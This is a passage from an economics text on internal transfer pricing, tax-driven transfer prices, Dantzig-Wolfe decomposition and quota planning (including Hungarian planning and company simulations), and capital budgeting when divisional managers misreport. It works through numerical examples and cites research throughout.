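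Enzer instead proposed charging the buyer the supplier's average cost for the quantity ordered. In the example this is q/4 a unit, so an order of 40 costs 10 a unit, or 400 in all. The buyer's payment always equals the supplier's total cost, so the buyer's profit equals the firm's. The buyer therefore orders 40 and gains nothing by ordering less. Headquarters can add a constant to the total payment to cover rent.

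Bonin (1978), in *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment*, found a fundamental mathematical error in Enzer's argument. Bonin concluded that marginal cost is the correct price if neither division manipulates it, which was all Hirshleifer had claimed, and that Hirshleifer's remarks about manipulation were also correct.

The example also supports Hirshleifer. Enzer's price works only as a schedule that changes with the size of the order. Under the schedule, one more unit raises the buyer's total payment by q/2, the supplier's marginal cost. If headquarters fixes the price at 10 before the buyer orders, as firms that charge average cost normally do, the buyer wants 45 units, the last of which costs more than 22 to make. Under the schedule, the supplier also earns the same profit at every quantity, so it has no reason of its own to produce 40. And headquarters needs to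 know the supplier's cost at every level of output, which is more than Hirshleifer's rule requires.

Enzer described a failed experiment in which the US Air Force told one of its test centers to operate like an independent firm and charge close to average cost. Enzer thought one of several reasons it failed was that a test center has high fixed costs, and that it would have been more reasonable to charge only average variable cost until the staff got used to the new system.

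### What headquarters does not know

Every version of the rule so far assumes that headquarters knows what the component costs to make. Baldenius thinks headquarters usually does not know this, at least for individual products, and considers Hirshleifer's result conceptually important but of limited practical value. If headquarters knew all the costs and revenues, it could simply order 40 units.

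If the firm asks the supplier for its cost, the supplier gains by overstating it. Unless somebody can dispute its figure, it will report a cost of 60, and the firm is back at the double markup. The supplier can exaggerate without inventing costs, because a division that makes many products shares its overheads among them, and Baldenius notes that it can often find ways to allocate more of them to the component it sells internally. Auditors can limit the exaggeration. If they would challenge any figure more than 10 above the true cost, the supplier reports 30, and the firm loses only 25. Brickley, Smith and Zimmerman (2020), in *Transfer Pricing and the Control of Internal Corporate Transactions*, see the central difficulty of transfer pricing as getting managers whose pay depends on the price to reveal what they know about costs.

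Headquarters could avoid the problem by using an outside price, which it can look up, but many firms make a component themselves because no competitive market for it exists. *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms* (Baldenius and Reichelstein, 2006) studies a supplier that is the only maker of a component and sells it to both its sister division and outside customers. The outside price then includes a markup, so charging it internally produces a double markup again. If the supplier has spare capacity, it will also choose the outside price partly for its effect on the internal one.

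Their remedy is an internal discount. Suppose the supplier can make only 40 units and outside customers will buy 80 − p units at a price of p. If the buyer pays the outside price, the supplier charges both 60 and sells 20 units to each, and the firm's total revenue is 2,800. Suppose headquarters then orders the supplier to give the buyer a discount of 15 a unit. The supplier raises the outside price to 65 and charges the buyer 50, selling 15 units outside and 25 to the buyer. The firm's revenue rises to 2,850, the most it can earn from 40 units.

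Baldenius and Reichelstein prove that some discount always helps when capacity is short. When the supplier has plenty of capacity, a discount may help or hurt, because the supplier responds by raising the outside price and may lose more sales there than the firm gains internally. Managers usually justify discounts by the lower cost of selling to a sister division, which requires no salesmen and leaves no bad debts. But the 50 in the example comes from better use of scarce capacity, and would remain even if internal and outside sales cost the same.

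### Bargaining after the money is spent

Headquarters can also let the two managers negotiate. If both know the supplier's cost and the buyer's revenue, they should agree on 40 units, which creates the most profit to divide, and argue only about the price. If they are equally strong bargainers, each gets a profit of 800, at a price of 40 per unit. The agreement has to fix the quantity as well, because a buyer free to choose the quantity at that price would order only 30.

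The prospect of bargaining can discourage a division from making an investment that would benefit the firm. Suppose a machine costing 300 would lower the supplier's unit cost from 20 to 10. The best quantity would rise to 45, and the firm's profit, before the cost of the machine, would rise from 1,600 to 2,025. The gain of 425 exceeds the price of the machine, so the firm should buy it. But the supplier would pay the whole 300 and, after bargaining, get only half the gain, or 212.50, so it does not buy the machine. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The divisions could avoid it by agreeing on terms in advance, but Baldenius and his co-authors observe that formal contracts between divisions are rare, and that the component may be impossible to specify before anyone has designed it.

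The buyer can face the same problem. Suppose it could spend 300 on advertising that would raise its net revenue by 10 a unit. That increase would also be worth 425 to the firm. The table shows how much of the 425 each investing division would receive under four pricing methods.

| Pricing method | Firm's profit before any investment | Supplier's gain from lowering its cost | Buyer's gain from advertising |
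|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier sets the price per unit | 1,200 | 212.50 | 106.25 |
| Managers bargain as equals | 1,600 | 212.50 | 212.50 |
| Price equals actual marginal cost | 1,600 | 0 | 425 |
| Supplier sets a unit price and a fixed fee | 1,600 | 425 | 0 |

A supplier that sets its own price gains no more from the machine than it would under bargaining. It keeps the full saving of 10 per unit instead of sharing it, but it sells half as many units, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. The buyer does worse than under bargaining, because the supplier sees that advertising has made the component more valuable and raises its price from 60 to 65. Negotiation therefore leads each division to invest at least as much, and it produces more trade.

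Baldenius and colleagues compare negotiated prices with prices based on the supplier's reported cost. Their main result is that negotiation is better as long as the supplier's share of the bargained profit is between a quarter and three-quarters. This assumes that both divisions can invest, demand is linear, and investment costs follow the same quadratic formula in each division.

The result depends on how the buyer's demand responds to price. Suppose the buyer needs exactly 40 units and would pay up to 60 for each. A supplier that sets the price will charge 60 and still sell 40, so there is no double markup and the supplier keeps everything it saves by cutting costs. Cost-based pricing then gives the supplier the right incentive to invest, while negotiation does not. The third row of the table suggests that cost-based pricing also does better when only the buyer can invest and auditors keep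 the supplier's reported cost close to the truth.

Headquarters can add a markup to actual cost to give the supplier some reason to cut its costs. The markup should be a fixed amount per unit, because with a percentage markup, a supplier that halves its cost also halves its margin. Even a fixed markup gives only a weak incentive in this example. With a markup of 10, the supplier would gain only 50 from the machine, because it benefits only from the five extra units the buyer orders.

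Headquarters could instead set the price at 20 in advance and leave it there. The supplier then keeps what it saves and the buyer keeps what it earns, so neither can exploit the other's investment. But headquarters has to guess the cost correctly. If materials become expensive and the true cost turns out to be 50, the buyer still takes 40 units when the best number is 25, and the firm earns 400 instead of 625.

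The case for negotiation is weaker when managers know less about each other's costs and revenues. Baldenius himself asks why headquarters, which designs the accounting system, wouldn't know these figures if both divisions do. When each side has private information, a supplier may hold out for too high a price and lose a sale that would have benefited the firm. Baldenius finds that negotiation still often produces more profitable trade than cost-based pricing, and advises headquarters to favour the division that has more private information and more important investments to make. Private information can even help a little, because a manager who doesn't know how much the other side can afford has to be more careful about demanding a high price.

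Haggling also takes managers' time, and it may be worse inside a firm than outside. *Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination*, an empirical comparison of internal and external markets, found that managers of profit-making divisions haggled over price adjustments and that renegotiation cost more than in comparable outside markets. In *The Visible Hand, The Invisible Hand and Efficiency*, Goldman and Gorton (2000) offer a reason why such bargaining reveals little. When two independent firms cannot agree on a price, no sale takes place and their negotiators may go unpaid. But headquarters will still want the product made and sold if two of its divisions cannot agree, so it cannot credibly threaten to withhold pay. Goldman and Gorton conclude that transfer prices cannot reproduce the information in market prices.

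### What companies do

In surveys cited by Baldenius and Reichelstein, between 30 and 45 percent of firms used market-based transfer prices. In one, by Price Waterhouse in 1984, 17 percent of firms charged the market price and 27 percent an adjusted market price. Market-based pricing is much more common than competitive markets for components, so many of these firms must be using prices that include a markup. One attraction of the method is that headquarters only has to find out what outsiders pay. Baldenius reports that firms that base prices on cost prefer standard costs, which they estimate beforehand, to actual costs. A supplying division that has to charge the standard cost keeps what it saves by becoming more efficient.

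The best-known fieldwork is by Robert Eccles, who interviewed more than 100 divisional and financial managers for a book published in 1985. According to Baldenius and Reichelstein, the managers' main concern about market-based prices was that the final product would be too expensive to compete if the selling division insisted on its usual margin, which is the double markup problem. One manager at a chemical company complained that the supplying division was not looking for more outside customers, because extra sales would have lowered the outside price and the transfer price with it. In the firms Eccles studied, internal discounts ranged from 5 to 40 percent and seemed to be larger for proprietary parts such as microelectronics, where one would expect a high outside markup.

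Eccles also found that managers cared about fairness, which Hirshleifer's rule leaves out. Sweeney and Sweeney summarize his view that fairness and the handling of conflict matter as much as divisional profit, and may help the firm earn more in the long run. A manager who thinks the price is unfair can withhold help that the price doesn't cover, for example by being slow with a rush order. This is a reason to use a two-part price, which can give the supplier a share of the profit without changing the quantity.

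Journal of Accountancy's *Figuring out transfer pricing* (2017) interviewed Clara Chen, whose team surveyed 210 divisional managers in China to study who should set the price. The team predicted how much freedom each division should have from factors such as how standardized the product was and how much the divisions depended on each other. Divisions with much more or much less freedom than predicted had less effective transfer pricing. Chen thinks this is because managers see both extremes as unfair. The evidence is suggestive, but the managers rated their own transfer pricing, and a manager who dislikes the process is likely to rate it low whatever its effect on profits.

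An experiment by Arnold, Elsinger and Rankin (2021) gives clearer evidence that intervention by headquarters can backfire. Participants negotiated transfer prices with varying involvement from headquarters. Agreements became less frequent and trade less efficient when headquarters could suggest a price, and efficiency fell further when it could impose one. A plausible reason is that negotiators who expect a better price from headquarters have less reason to compromise. If headquarters wants the benefits of negotiation, it may therefore have to let some negotiations fail.

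### Tax and the second job of the price

When the divisions are in different countries, the transfer price also determines where the company pays tax. Sweeney and Sweeney give the example of a French firm that makes a product for $40 and sells it to its Irish subsidiary for $40. The subsidiary sells it to the American parent for $120, and the parent resells it for $120. All $80 of profit appears in Ireland, where the tax rate in the example is 4 percent, so the company pays $3.20. It would have paid $27.20 at the American rate of 34 percent, or $38.40 at the French rate of 48 percent.

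Tax authorities respond by requiring an arm's-length price, one that unrelated companies would have agreed on. Such a price can be far from marginal cost. Sweeney and Sweeney describe a case in which the Irish subsidiary of Bausch and Lomb, an American maker of contact lenses, sold lenses to its parent for $7.50 each. The US tax authority objected that the parent could have made them for $1.50 each, but a court accepted $7.50 because independent manufacturers charged distributors comparable prices. If $1.50 was close to the marginal cost, an American sales manager who had to treat $7.50 as the cost of a lens would have sold too few.

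A company can avoid this by using one price for tax and another for its managers. Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein (2003), in *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing*, work out what the second price should be if the firm judges divisions by their profit after tax. If s is the tax rate in the supplier's country, the managers' price should be

(1 − s) × marginal cost + s × tax price.

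Suppose that in the original example, where marginal cost is 20, the supplier's country taxes profit at 20 percent and the buyer's at 40 percent. The authorities will accept any price from 20 to 50. The company should use 50 for tax, since this moves the most profit to the country with the lower rate. The managers' price is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50, or 26. The buyer orders 45 units, more than the 40 that were best without tax, because each unit it buys now also reduces the company's tax bill. Profit after tax is 1,215.

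If the company uses a single price, it has to compromise. A price of 50 keeps the tax on each unit low but cuts the order to 25 units, for an after-tax profit of 975. At a price of 20, the buyer orders 40 units, but all the profit appears in the high-tax country, and the company keeps 960. The best single price is 36, at which the buyer orders 32 units and the company keeps 1,024. Using one price for both purposes costs the company 191, or about 16 percent of what it could have earned.

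Most multinational firms nevertheless use one set of prices, according to Baldenius and colleagues, partly for simplicity and partly because a second set could become evidence in a dispute with the tax authorities. They cite a 1999 article in which 77 percent of a "best practices" group of large companies kept two sets of books, compared with 25 percent of other companies. Baldenius also notes that firms cannot use negotiated prices for tax reporting, so a multinational with one set has to give up the method that his models often favour.

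The fear of disputes is reasonable. EY (2025) surveyed 1,934 senior tax executives and reported that disputes over transfer pricing were increasing. Many countries have also adopted a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals, which Financier Worldwide's *Transfer pricing* advises companies to consider when they set transfer prices. At 15 percent, the tax on the Irish subsidiary's $80 would be $12 instead of $3.20, so the company would gain less by moving profit there. If the rates in two countries were equal, the company would save no tax by moving profit between them, and a single price at marginal cost would coordinate the divisions without raising the tax bill. But the authorities would have to accept that price, and an independent supplier would be unlikely to agree to a price that never covered its rent.

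## A headquarters that coordinates divisions through prices and quotas

Hirshleifer's rule, that a transfer price should equal marginal cost, is of little use until headquarters knows the marginal cost. That cost is hard to determine when divisions share a machine, because the cost of an hour includes what another division would have earned using the machine. *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) showed how headquarters could find such costs. Headquarters announces prices for the shared resources, each division replies with its best plan at those prices, and headquarters combines the plans and revises the prices.

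### Prices, proposals and weights

The method is for linear programs. A linear program is the problem of choosing quantities to maximize a total, such as profit, when every unit of an activity adds the same amount to the total and uses the same amount of each resource. Doubling the output of a product therefore doubles both its profit and its use of machine time. For a company with n divisions, the problem is to

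maximize c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ ≤ a,

and Bⱼxⱼ ≤ bⱼ, xⱼ ≥ 0 for each division j.

Here xⱼ lists how much of each activity division j does, and cⱼ lists the profit per unit. Aⱼ shows how much of each shared resource one unit of each activity uses, and a lists the amounts available. Bⱼ and bⱼ describe limits that apply only to division j, such as the size of its plant.

In a small example, division 1 earns a profit of 4 per unit and can make up to 6 units, while division 2 earns 3 per unit and can make up to 8. Each unit takes one hour on a shared machine, which is available for 10 hours. Headquarters knows the machine's hours but not the divisions' profits or capacities.

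Headquarters begins by announcing a price p for an hour. Each division then looks for the plan that leaves it the most profit after it has paid for its hours, which means that division j has to

maximize (cⱼ − pAⱼ)xⱼ subject to Bⱼxⱼ ≤ bⱼ, xⱼ ≥ 0.

Each division reports its plan's profit, before any payment for hours, and the number of hours the plan needs. If the opening price is 0, division 1 proposes 6 units and division 2 proposes 8. Each plan has a profit of 24, and together they need 14 hours.

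Headquarters now gives each proposal a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of one half means that the division carries out half of everything in the plan. If xⱼˢ is the plan that division j proposed in round s, and λⱼˢ is its weight, headquarters has to

maximize the sum of (cⱼxⱼˢ)λⱼˢ over all divisions and rounds

subject to: the sum of (Aⱼxⱼˢ)λⱼˢ ≤ a, and each division's weights add up to 1.

Doing nothing also counts as a plan in the example, so a division can carry out part of a proposal. Division 1's proposal earns 4 an hour and division 2's earns 3, so headquarters accepts all of the first and uses the remaining 4 hours for half of the second. The firm earns 24 + 12 = 36.

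One more hour would let division 2 make another unit and earn 3, so the shadow price of an hour is 3. Headquarters announces this as the new price. Division 1 still earns 1 on each unit after paying for the hour, and proposes 6 units again. Division 2 now breaks even on every unit and has nothing better to propose, so the exchange ends.

Headquarters can check that 36 is the maximum profit. The firm's profit is what the divisions keep after paying for their hours, plus what they pay. At a price of 3, division 1 can keep at most 6 and division 2 nothing. Their payments cannot exceed 30, because there are only 10 hours to buy, so no plan can earn more than 36. The same reasoning at a price of 0 gives a ceiling of 24 + 24 = 48, so headquarters knew after the first proposals that its plan was at most 12 short of the best. In a larger problem, headquarters can use such a ceiling to decide whether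 to stop early.

Dantzig and Wolfe showed that the exchange always ends after a finite number of rounds. A division can answer any price with a plan at a corner of its range, where its own limits stop it from going further, and the number of corners is finite. But a large division can have very many corners, so the exchange may still take many rounds.

The method depends on headquarters keeping the old proposals. Dirickx and Jennergren (1979), in *Systems Analysis by Multilevel Methods*, trace the idea of finding prices by trial and error to a 1930s debate. Von Mises had argued that a socialist economy could not plan production rationally, because without markets for raw materials and machines it would have no prices to guide it. Taylor and Lange replied that a central planning board could announce prices and adjust them after seeing which goods ran short and which piled up. In the ten-hour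 example, that procedure never settles. At any price below 3, the divisions want 14 hours and the board must raise the price. At any price between 3 and 4, they want only 6 hours and the board must lower it. Dantzig and Wolfe's headquarters avoids this because it has kept the plan for 8 units and can order half of it.

### Why the right price is not enough

A price of 3 is correct, but it does not determine how much division 2 will make. The division earns 3 on each unit and pays 3 for the hour, so it is indifferent among all outputs from 0 to 8 units, while the firm needs it to make exactly 4.

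| Price of an hour | Division 1 wants | Division 2 wants | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Exactly 3 | 6 | anything from 0 to 8 | 6 to 14 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, showed that in many cases no prices exist that will lead divisions to make independent decisions that are best for the company. According to Dirickx and Jennergren, apart from some special cases, prices alone fail in a linear program whenever the company has a single best plan and that plan uses up at least one shared resource.

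The reason is that a division with constant profit per unit has no motive to stop partway. If a unit is worth making at the going price, so is the next one, up to the division's own limit. But the shared resource usually runs out while some division is partway through its range. Linear programming theory shows that this affects at most one division per shared resource, which then needs a mixture of plans. In a firm with 50 divisions and one shared machine, the right price will normally determine what 49 of them do. Headquarters has to instruct only the last one, although that one may be large.

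In *A note on the possibility of decentralization in a model of allocation*, Maiti and Sengupta (1973) took Baumol and Fabian's conclusion to mean that the best plan for an economy is not, in general, the best for each of its sectors, and showed that this is false. The reason follows from the calculation that proved 36 to be the maximum. At a price of 3, the most that the divisions can keep, 6 and 0, and the most they can pay, 30, add up to the 36 that the firm earns. If either division could keep more than the firm's plan gives it, the sum would exceed 36. So the firm's plan must already give each division one of its own best choices.

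Both sides are right about the example. At a price of 3, making 4 units is among division 2's best choices, as Maiti and Sengupta's argument requires. But the division has no reason to choose 4 over 0 or 8, and Baumol and Fabian's claim was about what prices lead divisions to do. Maiti and Sengupta's point still matters in practice, because division 2 loses nothing by obeying an order to make 4. Headquarters only has to tell it which of several equally good plans to follow, whereas in the firm where long production runs filled the sales department's warehouse, production had to give up 100 for the good of the whole.

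Prices work better when each extra unit earns less than the one before, as with the two workshops that shared a press. At a price of 4.5 an hour, the first workshop stops after 4 hours and the second after 6, which is the best split of the 10 hours. Returns also fall when a division has to cut its price to sell more. Hass's *Transfer Pricing in a Decentralized Firm* (1968) studies such firms and uses a similar exchange of messages to find the internal prices that maximize the company's profit.

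In the linear case, Dantzig and Wolfe's procedure has to end with an order from headquarters. They thought it gave "a certain rationale" for decentralized decisions, and the divisions do work out their own proposals. But headquarters chooses the final weights for those proposals, and division 2 makes 4 units because headquarters tells it to carry out half of its plan.

### Price schedules and rankings

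Headquarters can avoid giving this order if it charges more per hour to a division that uses more hours. Jennergren developed the idea in *Decentralization on the Basis of Price Schedules in Linear Decomposable Resource-Allocation Problems* (1972). For a single resource, a division that uses h hours pays r + kh per hour, and headquarters chooses r and k.

Suppose headquarters sets r at 2 and k at one eighth. If division 2 makes 4 units, it pays 2.50 an hour, or 10 in all, and keeps 2 of its profit of 12. If it makes 3 or 5 units, it keeps only 1.875, so it now does best by making 4. Division 1 faces the same schedule and still makes 6 units, because each unit adds more to its profit than to its bill. According to Dirickx and Jennergren, a suitable r and k exist for every linear program that has a solution.

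A schedule also reduces the harm from mistakes. If division 2 actually earns 3.25 a unit, a flat price of 3 leads it to raise its output to 8 units, which puts the firm four hours over its limit. Under the schedule, the division makes 5 units and the firm is only one hour over. But the schedule charges large users more for the same hour, so a division can cut its bill by splitting into two on paper.

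Another remedy is to send the divisions a ranking along with the prices. In *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models* (1975), Kydland found that in many problems headquarters then does not need to assign weights. He also gave a test for whether the procedure will work in a particular problem.

The ten-hour example suggests two ways to use a ranking. Headquarters can rank division 2's goals, telling it to maximize its profit after paying for hours and, if several plans tie, to choose the one that uses up the remaining hours. At a price of 3, division 2 will then make 4 units if it knows how many hours division 1 has taken. Headquarters can instead rank the divisions. If division 1 chooses first, they make 6 and 4 units even if the hours are free. If division 2 chooses first, it takes 8 hours, and the firm earns only 32. Ranking the divisions would not have worked for the two workshops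 with the press, which fell short of the best total whichever went first. Their hours needed a price because the best plan gave neither workshop all the hours it wanted.

### Planning by quotas

Headquarters can also reverse the messages. It gives each division a quota of hours, and the division reports a price, which is what one more hour would be worth to it. Headquarters then moves hours to the division that values an extra hour more. In the example, the right quotas are 6 and 4. With a quota of 4, division 2 has a clear reason to make 4 units, because each earns 3 and the division no longer pays for hours.

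Kornai and Liptak, who worked on Hungary's economic plans, published a method of this kind in 1965. As Dirickx and Jennergren describe it, after each round headquarters averages the values each division has reported so far and draws up an extreme plan, which gives all the hours to the division with the higher average. It then sets the next quotas by averaging the starting quotas and all the extreme plans so far. If headquarters starts by giving each division 5 hours, the first rounds go as follows.

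| Round | Quota of division 1 | Quota of division 2 | Firm's profit | Value of one more hour to division 1 | Value of one more hour to division 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 31.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 33.75 | 4 | 3 |

After the second round, for example, division 1's average is 2 and division 2's is 3, so the next extreme plan gives division 2 everything. The quotas keep swinging around 6 and 4, and the swings get smaller. Profit can reach 35.8 in the sixth round and fall back to 34.7 in the seventh. If headquarters runs enough rounds, the quotas get as close to the best ones as it likes, but they match them exactly only in special cases.

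A headquarters that keeps every report can do much better. From the first round it learns that division 1 cannot earn more than 4 an hour and division 2 cannot earn more than 3, so it gives all 10 hours to division 1. Division 1 replies that it earns only 24 and has no use for more time. Headquarters then knows that division 1 can earn 4 an hour up to a total of 24, so it sets the best quotas, 6 hours for division 1 and 4 for division 2. Dirickx and Jennergren call this the ten Kate method. Kornai and Liptak settled for averages because, in about 1962, the standard programs in Hungary could handle at most 100 constraints, and a headquarters that keeps every report soon needs more.

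### Increasing returns and indivisible choices

All the methods so far treat half a plan as earning half the profit, which is wrong if returns increase with scale. Suppose that division 2 earns 3x²/8 on x units, so that 8 units still earn 24 but 4 units earn only 6. At a price of 0, it makes the same proposal as before, 8 units with a profit of 24. Headquarters again accepts half, expects a total profit of 36 and sets a price of 3. At that price, division 2 still can't propose anything better than 0 or 8 units, so the exchange ends. The firm actually earns 24 + 6 = 30. It could have earned 32 if division 1 had made 2 units and division 2 had made 8.

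No price makes the firm's best plan a best choice for both divisions, so Maiti and Sengupta's result no longer holds. Division 1 will stop at 2 units only if the price is 4, which makes it indifferent. But at that price, division 2 would pay 32 for hours in which it earns 24, so it would produce nothing.

Quotas of 2 and 8 would work, but headquarters may not find them. If it starts from 6 and 4, moving one hour from division 1 to division 2 lowers division 1's profit by 4 and raises division 2's by about 3.4, so total profit falls from 30 to about 29.4. Moving a second hour brings the total to 29.5, and it exceeds 30 only after a third. A headquarters that moves one hour at a time, and only when the move raises total profit, will therefore stay at 30.

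Indivisible choices cause the same trouble. If division 2 uses its 8 hours to build one large machine, an order to carry out half the plan produces half a machine, which earns nothing. Headquarters could ask each division for a table of what it would earn under every possible combination of quotas. This is easy with one resource, but with six resources and ten possible quotas for each, the table has a million entries.

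Vietorisz, in a paper for the United Nations' industrial development organization, asked how such problems affect decentralization by prices, and complained that economic theory had little to offer. Dirickx and Jennergren say that planners fall back on rules of thumb, which may work well but come with no guarantee. But the ceiling on profit is still valid. In both versions of the example, no plan can earn more than 36, so a headquarters that finds a plan earning 32 knows it is within 4 of the best.

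### Hungary, Mexico and two factories

Kornai's group in Hungary made probably the most extensive attempt to use these methods in national planning. Its model for the 1966–1970 five-year plan covered production, investment and foreign trade in 491 products. The model divided the economy into 45 sectors and had 2,424 variables and 2,055 constraints, 67 of which concerned the whole country. This time the group chose a variant of Dantzig and Wolfe's method over the Kornai-Liptak method, because profit can fall from one round to the next in the latter. After every round, the researchers used their judgment to set new quotas and targets for each part of the economy. Kornai called this "man-machine planning".

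The group started from the official plan, which had been drawn up by traditional methods, and worked out what each part of the economy could achieve with exactly the resources the plan gave it. Every result was better than the official plan, so some of the improvement came from better use of existing quotas rather than from coordination. After three or four rounds, the combined plan was noticeably better than the official one by the model's own objectives. The work was an experiment that ran from 1966 to 1968, when the official plan was already under way. The researchers discussed the results with the National Planning Bureau and may have influenced some decisions.

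One team of researchers did all the calculations for both the center and the sectors, and the ministries exchanged no messages. The method had mainly been a way around the limits of the computers. When better software became available, the group built an even larger model for the 1971–1975 plan and solved it as a single problem.

Planners studying Mexico's economy in the early 1970s mostly did without an exchange of this kind. They built five models, ranging from the national economy to a single farming district, but the models differed too much to combine into one. The national model could supply shadow prices for capital and foreign exchange to the energy and agriculture models, but except in some experiments, the planners did not feed results from those models back into it. They called this approach "suboptimization", using the word in the RAND economists' neutral sense. One of their questions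 was whether it gave a satisfactory plan for the whole country.

For companies, the best evidence comes from two simulations with real data, which Dirickx and Jennergren report in detail. They thought a real company would tolerate at most three or four rounds of messages, so the test was whether a good plan would appear that quickly.

Ljung and Selmer (1975) simulated Dantzig and Wolfe's method in a Swedish paperboard factory with four sales areas. The areas shared only six constraints, four on machine capacity and two on the mix of products. Headquarters began with high prices for machine time so that the first proposals would not exceed capacity. The combined plan earned 78 percent of the maximum profit in the first round, 97 percent in the third and 98 percent in the fourth, and reached the maximum in the ninth.

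Ljung and Selmer also compared ways of carrying out the final plan. When headquarters announced only the final prices, the sales areas chose plans that broke the shared limits. One of these plans would have earned 102 percent of the maximum if the factory had been able to produce it. Headquarters did better by ordering each area to carry out the weighted mixture of its proposals. It did best by giving each area a quota and letting it plan within that limit, which brought the firm to 99.6 percent of the maximum within four rounds. An area with a quota can improve on the mixture of its proposals because it knows its own customers.

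Christensen and Obel (1976) got much worse results for a Danish slaughterhouse. Its purchasing, production and sales departments shared 184 constraints, all of which kept them from using or selling more of a product than they received. When all the departments took part separately, Dantzig and Wolfe's method produced no workable plan in the first ten rounds. The production department's problem was too complicated for headquarters to learn about through a few proposals. When headquarters took over purchasing and production and exchanged messages only with the sales departments, it found a workable plan at once but needed about eleven rounds to reach 90 percent of the maximum.

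Quotas also failed at first. They worked only once headquarters knew in advance the minimum amounts each sales department had to deliver, and the plan then reached about 75 percent of the maximum in four rounds. The slaughterhouse hardly needed either method, because it already solved the whole problem every week as one linear program. Exchanging messages makes more sense where headquarters cannot collect all the data, but the slaughterhouse example shows that a few rounds may not be a good substitute for the data. Both simulations also assumed that departments would report honestly.

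The paperboard factory already had a rough version of the exchange. The heads of the sales areas submitted delivery plans, headquarters replied with counterproposals, and the heads revised their plans once more before headquarters decided. But as of 1979, Dirickx and Jennergren knew of no company that had adopted one of the formal methods as its planning procedure, despite a large theoretical literature recommending it. They doubted that the methods would be useful as planning procedures.

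The methods did better as ways of splitting up a calculation. Dirickx and Jennergren describe successful uses of related techniques in production planning and in scheduling cargo ships, although they thought Dantzig and Wolfe's own method had no clear advantage over ordinary linear programming software. SAS's commercial software still offers that method for linear programs and for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, according to its manual *The Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition Algorithm*. In this software, the "divisions" are blocks of a single calculation, and the program has all their data from the start.

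## Dividing a capital budget among divisions that know more than headquarters

The paperboard and slaughterhouse simulations assumed that departments would report honestly. That assumption is hard to defend when headquarters divides its capital budget, the money for new plant, equipment and research. A manager usually knows more than headquarters about a proposed project, and may want the money even if the project is bad. But even when everyone reports honestly, a division can turn down a good project because headquarters judges the division by the wrong criterion.

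### Return on investment

A common criterion is return on investment, a division's yearly profit divided by the capital it uses. Suppose a division earns 25 on capital of 100, a return of 25 percent. Its manager could add a project that earns 3.6 a year on another 20 of capital. The firm pays 12 percent for capital, so the extra capital would cost 2.4 a year and the firm would gain 1.2. But the division's return would fall to 23.8 percent (28.6 on 120), so the manager refuses.

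The usual remedy is to judge the division by its profit after a charge for capital. With a 12 percent charge, that profit is 25 − 12 = 13 without the project and 28.6 − 14.4 = 14.2 with it, so the manager accepts the project.

Return on investment also leads weak divisions to grow too much. A division that earns 8 on 100 can raise its return from 8 to 8.3 percent with a project that earns 2 on 20, even though the capital for that project costs the firm 2.4. A strong division can raise its return by shrinking. If a division with capital of 100 earns 17 on one half and 8 on the other, closing the second half raises its return from 25 to 34 percent, but the firm loses 8 a year in earnings and saves only 6 in capital costs. Like targets destroyed per dollar in McKean's bombing example, return on investment ignores scale.

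A capital charge is a price, like the transfer prices and machine-hour prices of the earlier cases. Yet Taggart, in *Capital Allocation in Multidivision Firms*, observes that firms commonly ration capital to their divisions instead of letting them use as much as they want at a set price, even when the firm has no trouble raising money. Taggart argues that rationing works better when managers do not see the full consequences of their investments for the rest of the firm, while a price works better when managers have valuable information that they cannot easily pass on. Many firms seem to mix the two.

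### Why managers misreport

Managers have reasons to lie to headquarters about what their divisions need and can produce. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* criticizes earlier theory, much of which left these reasons out. If managers did not care how much capital they received, headquarters could simply ask them what they would earn with it. But a generous budget pays for extra staff and better offices and leaves room for mistakes, so managers overstate what a project needs. A low production target is easier to reach, so they understate what the division can make. A department with money left in December may spend it on something it hardly needs, because returning it would suggest the department could manage with less next year. BCG, a consultancy, lists "year-end spending fever" among the usual faults of budgeting.

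The direction of the error in a forecast depends on what headquarters will use it for. A manager who wants approval for a new plant forecasts high sales, while one who is negotiating a sales target forecasts low ones. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey of large American firms in which 80 percent of respondents thought capital proposals overstated future revenue. Some of the error is unintentional. In the survey, 37 percent thought the overstatement was intentional, and 36 percent attributed it to inexperience.

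Most respondents also agreed that the people who evaluate forecasts adjust them for optimism. The adjustment helps if everyone exaggerates by the same amount, but it penalizes honest managers. If headquarters cuts every forecast by a fifth, a manager who expects 100 has to forecast 125 for headquarters to arrive at 100.

### Rationing and slack

Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, studied what headquarters should do if it knows that managers will misreport. They defined slack as resources beyond the minimum that a task requires. Rationing means giving a division so little capital that additional capital would earn more than it cost. They showed that the best available policy usually includes some of each, even though both look like mistakes.

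Baiman, Heinle and Saouma's *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack* describes a model in which only the manager knows a project's rate of return, and the manager can consume any money the project does not need. Suppose, similarly, that a project will bring in 112 next year, which is worth 100 today if capital costs 12 percent. It needs an investment of 85, 90 or 98, each equally likely, and only the manager knows which. Auditors would notice if the manager spent the surplus on a holiday, but they can't easily tell whether equipment is necessary.

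| Budget offered | Firm's gain if project needs 85 | If it needs 90 | If it needs 98 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 98 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Headquarters should offer 90. If the project needs 98, the manager cannot carry it out, and the firm loses a gain of 2. If it needs 85, the manager keeps 5 as slack. If headquarters knew the true figure, it would gain 9 on average, so the manager's private information costs the firm an average of 2.3. A budget of 98 would fund every project but leave the manager with 7 of slack on average. Cutting the budget to 85 would eliminate that slack, but two projects out of three would go unfunded.

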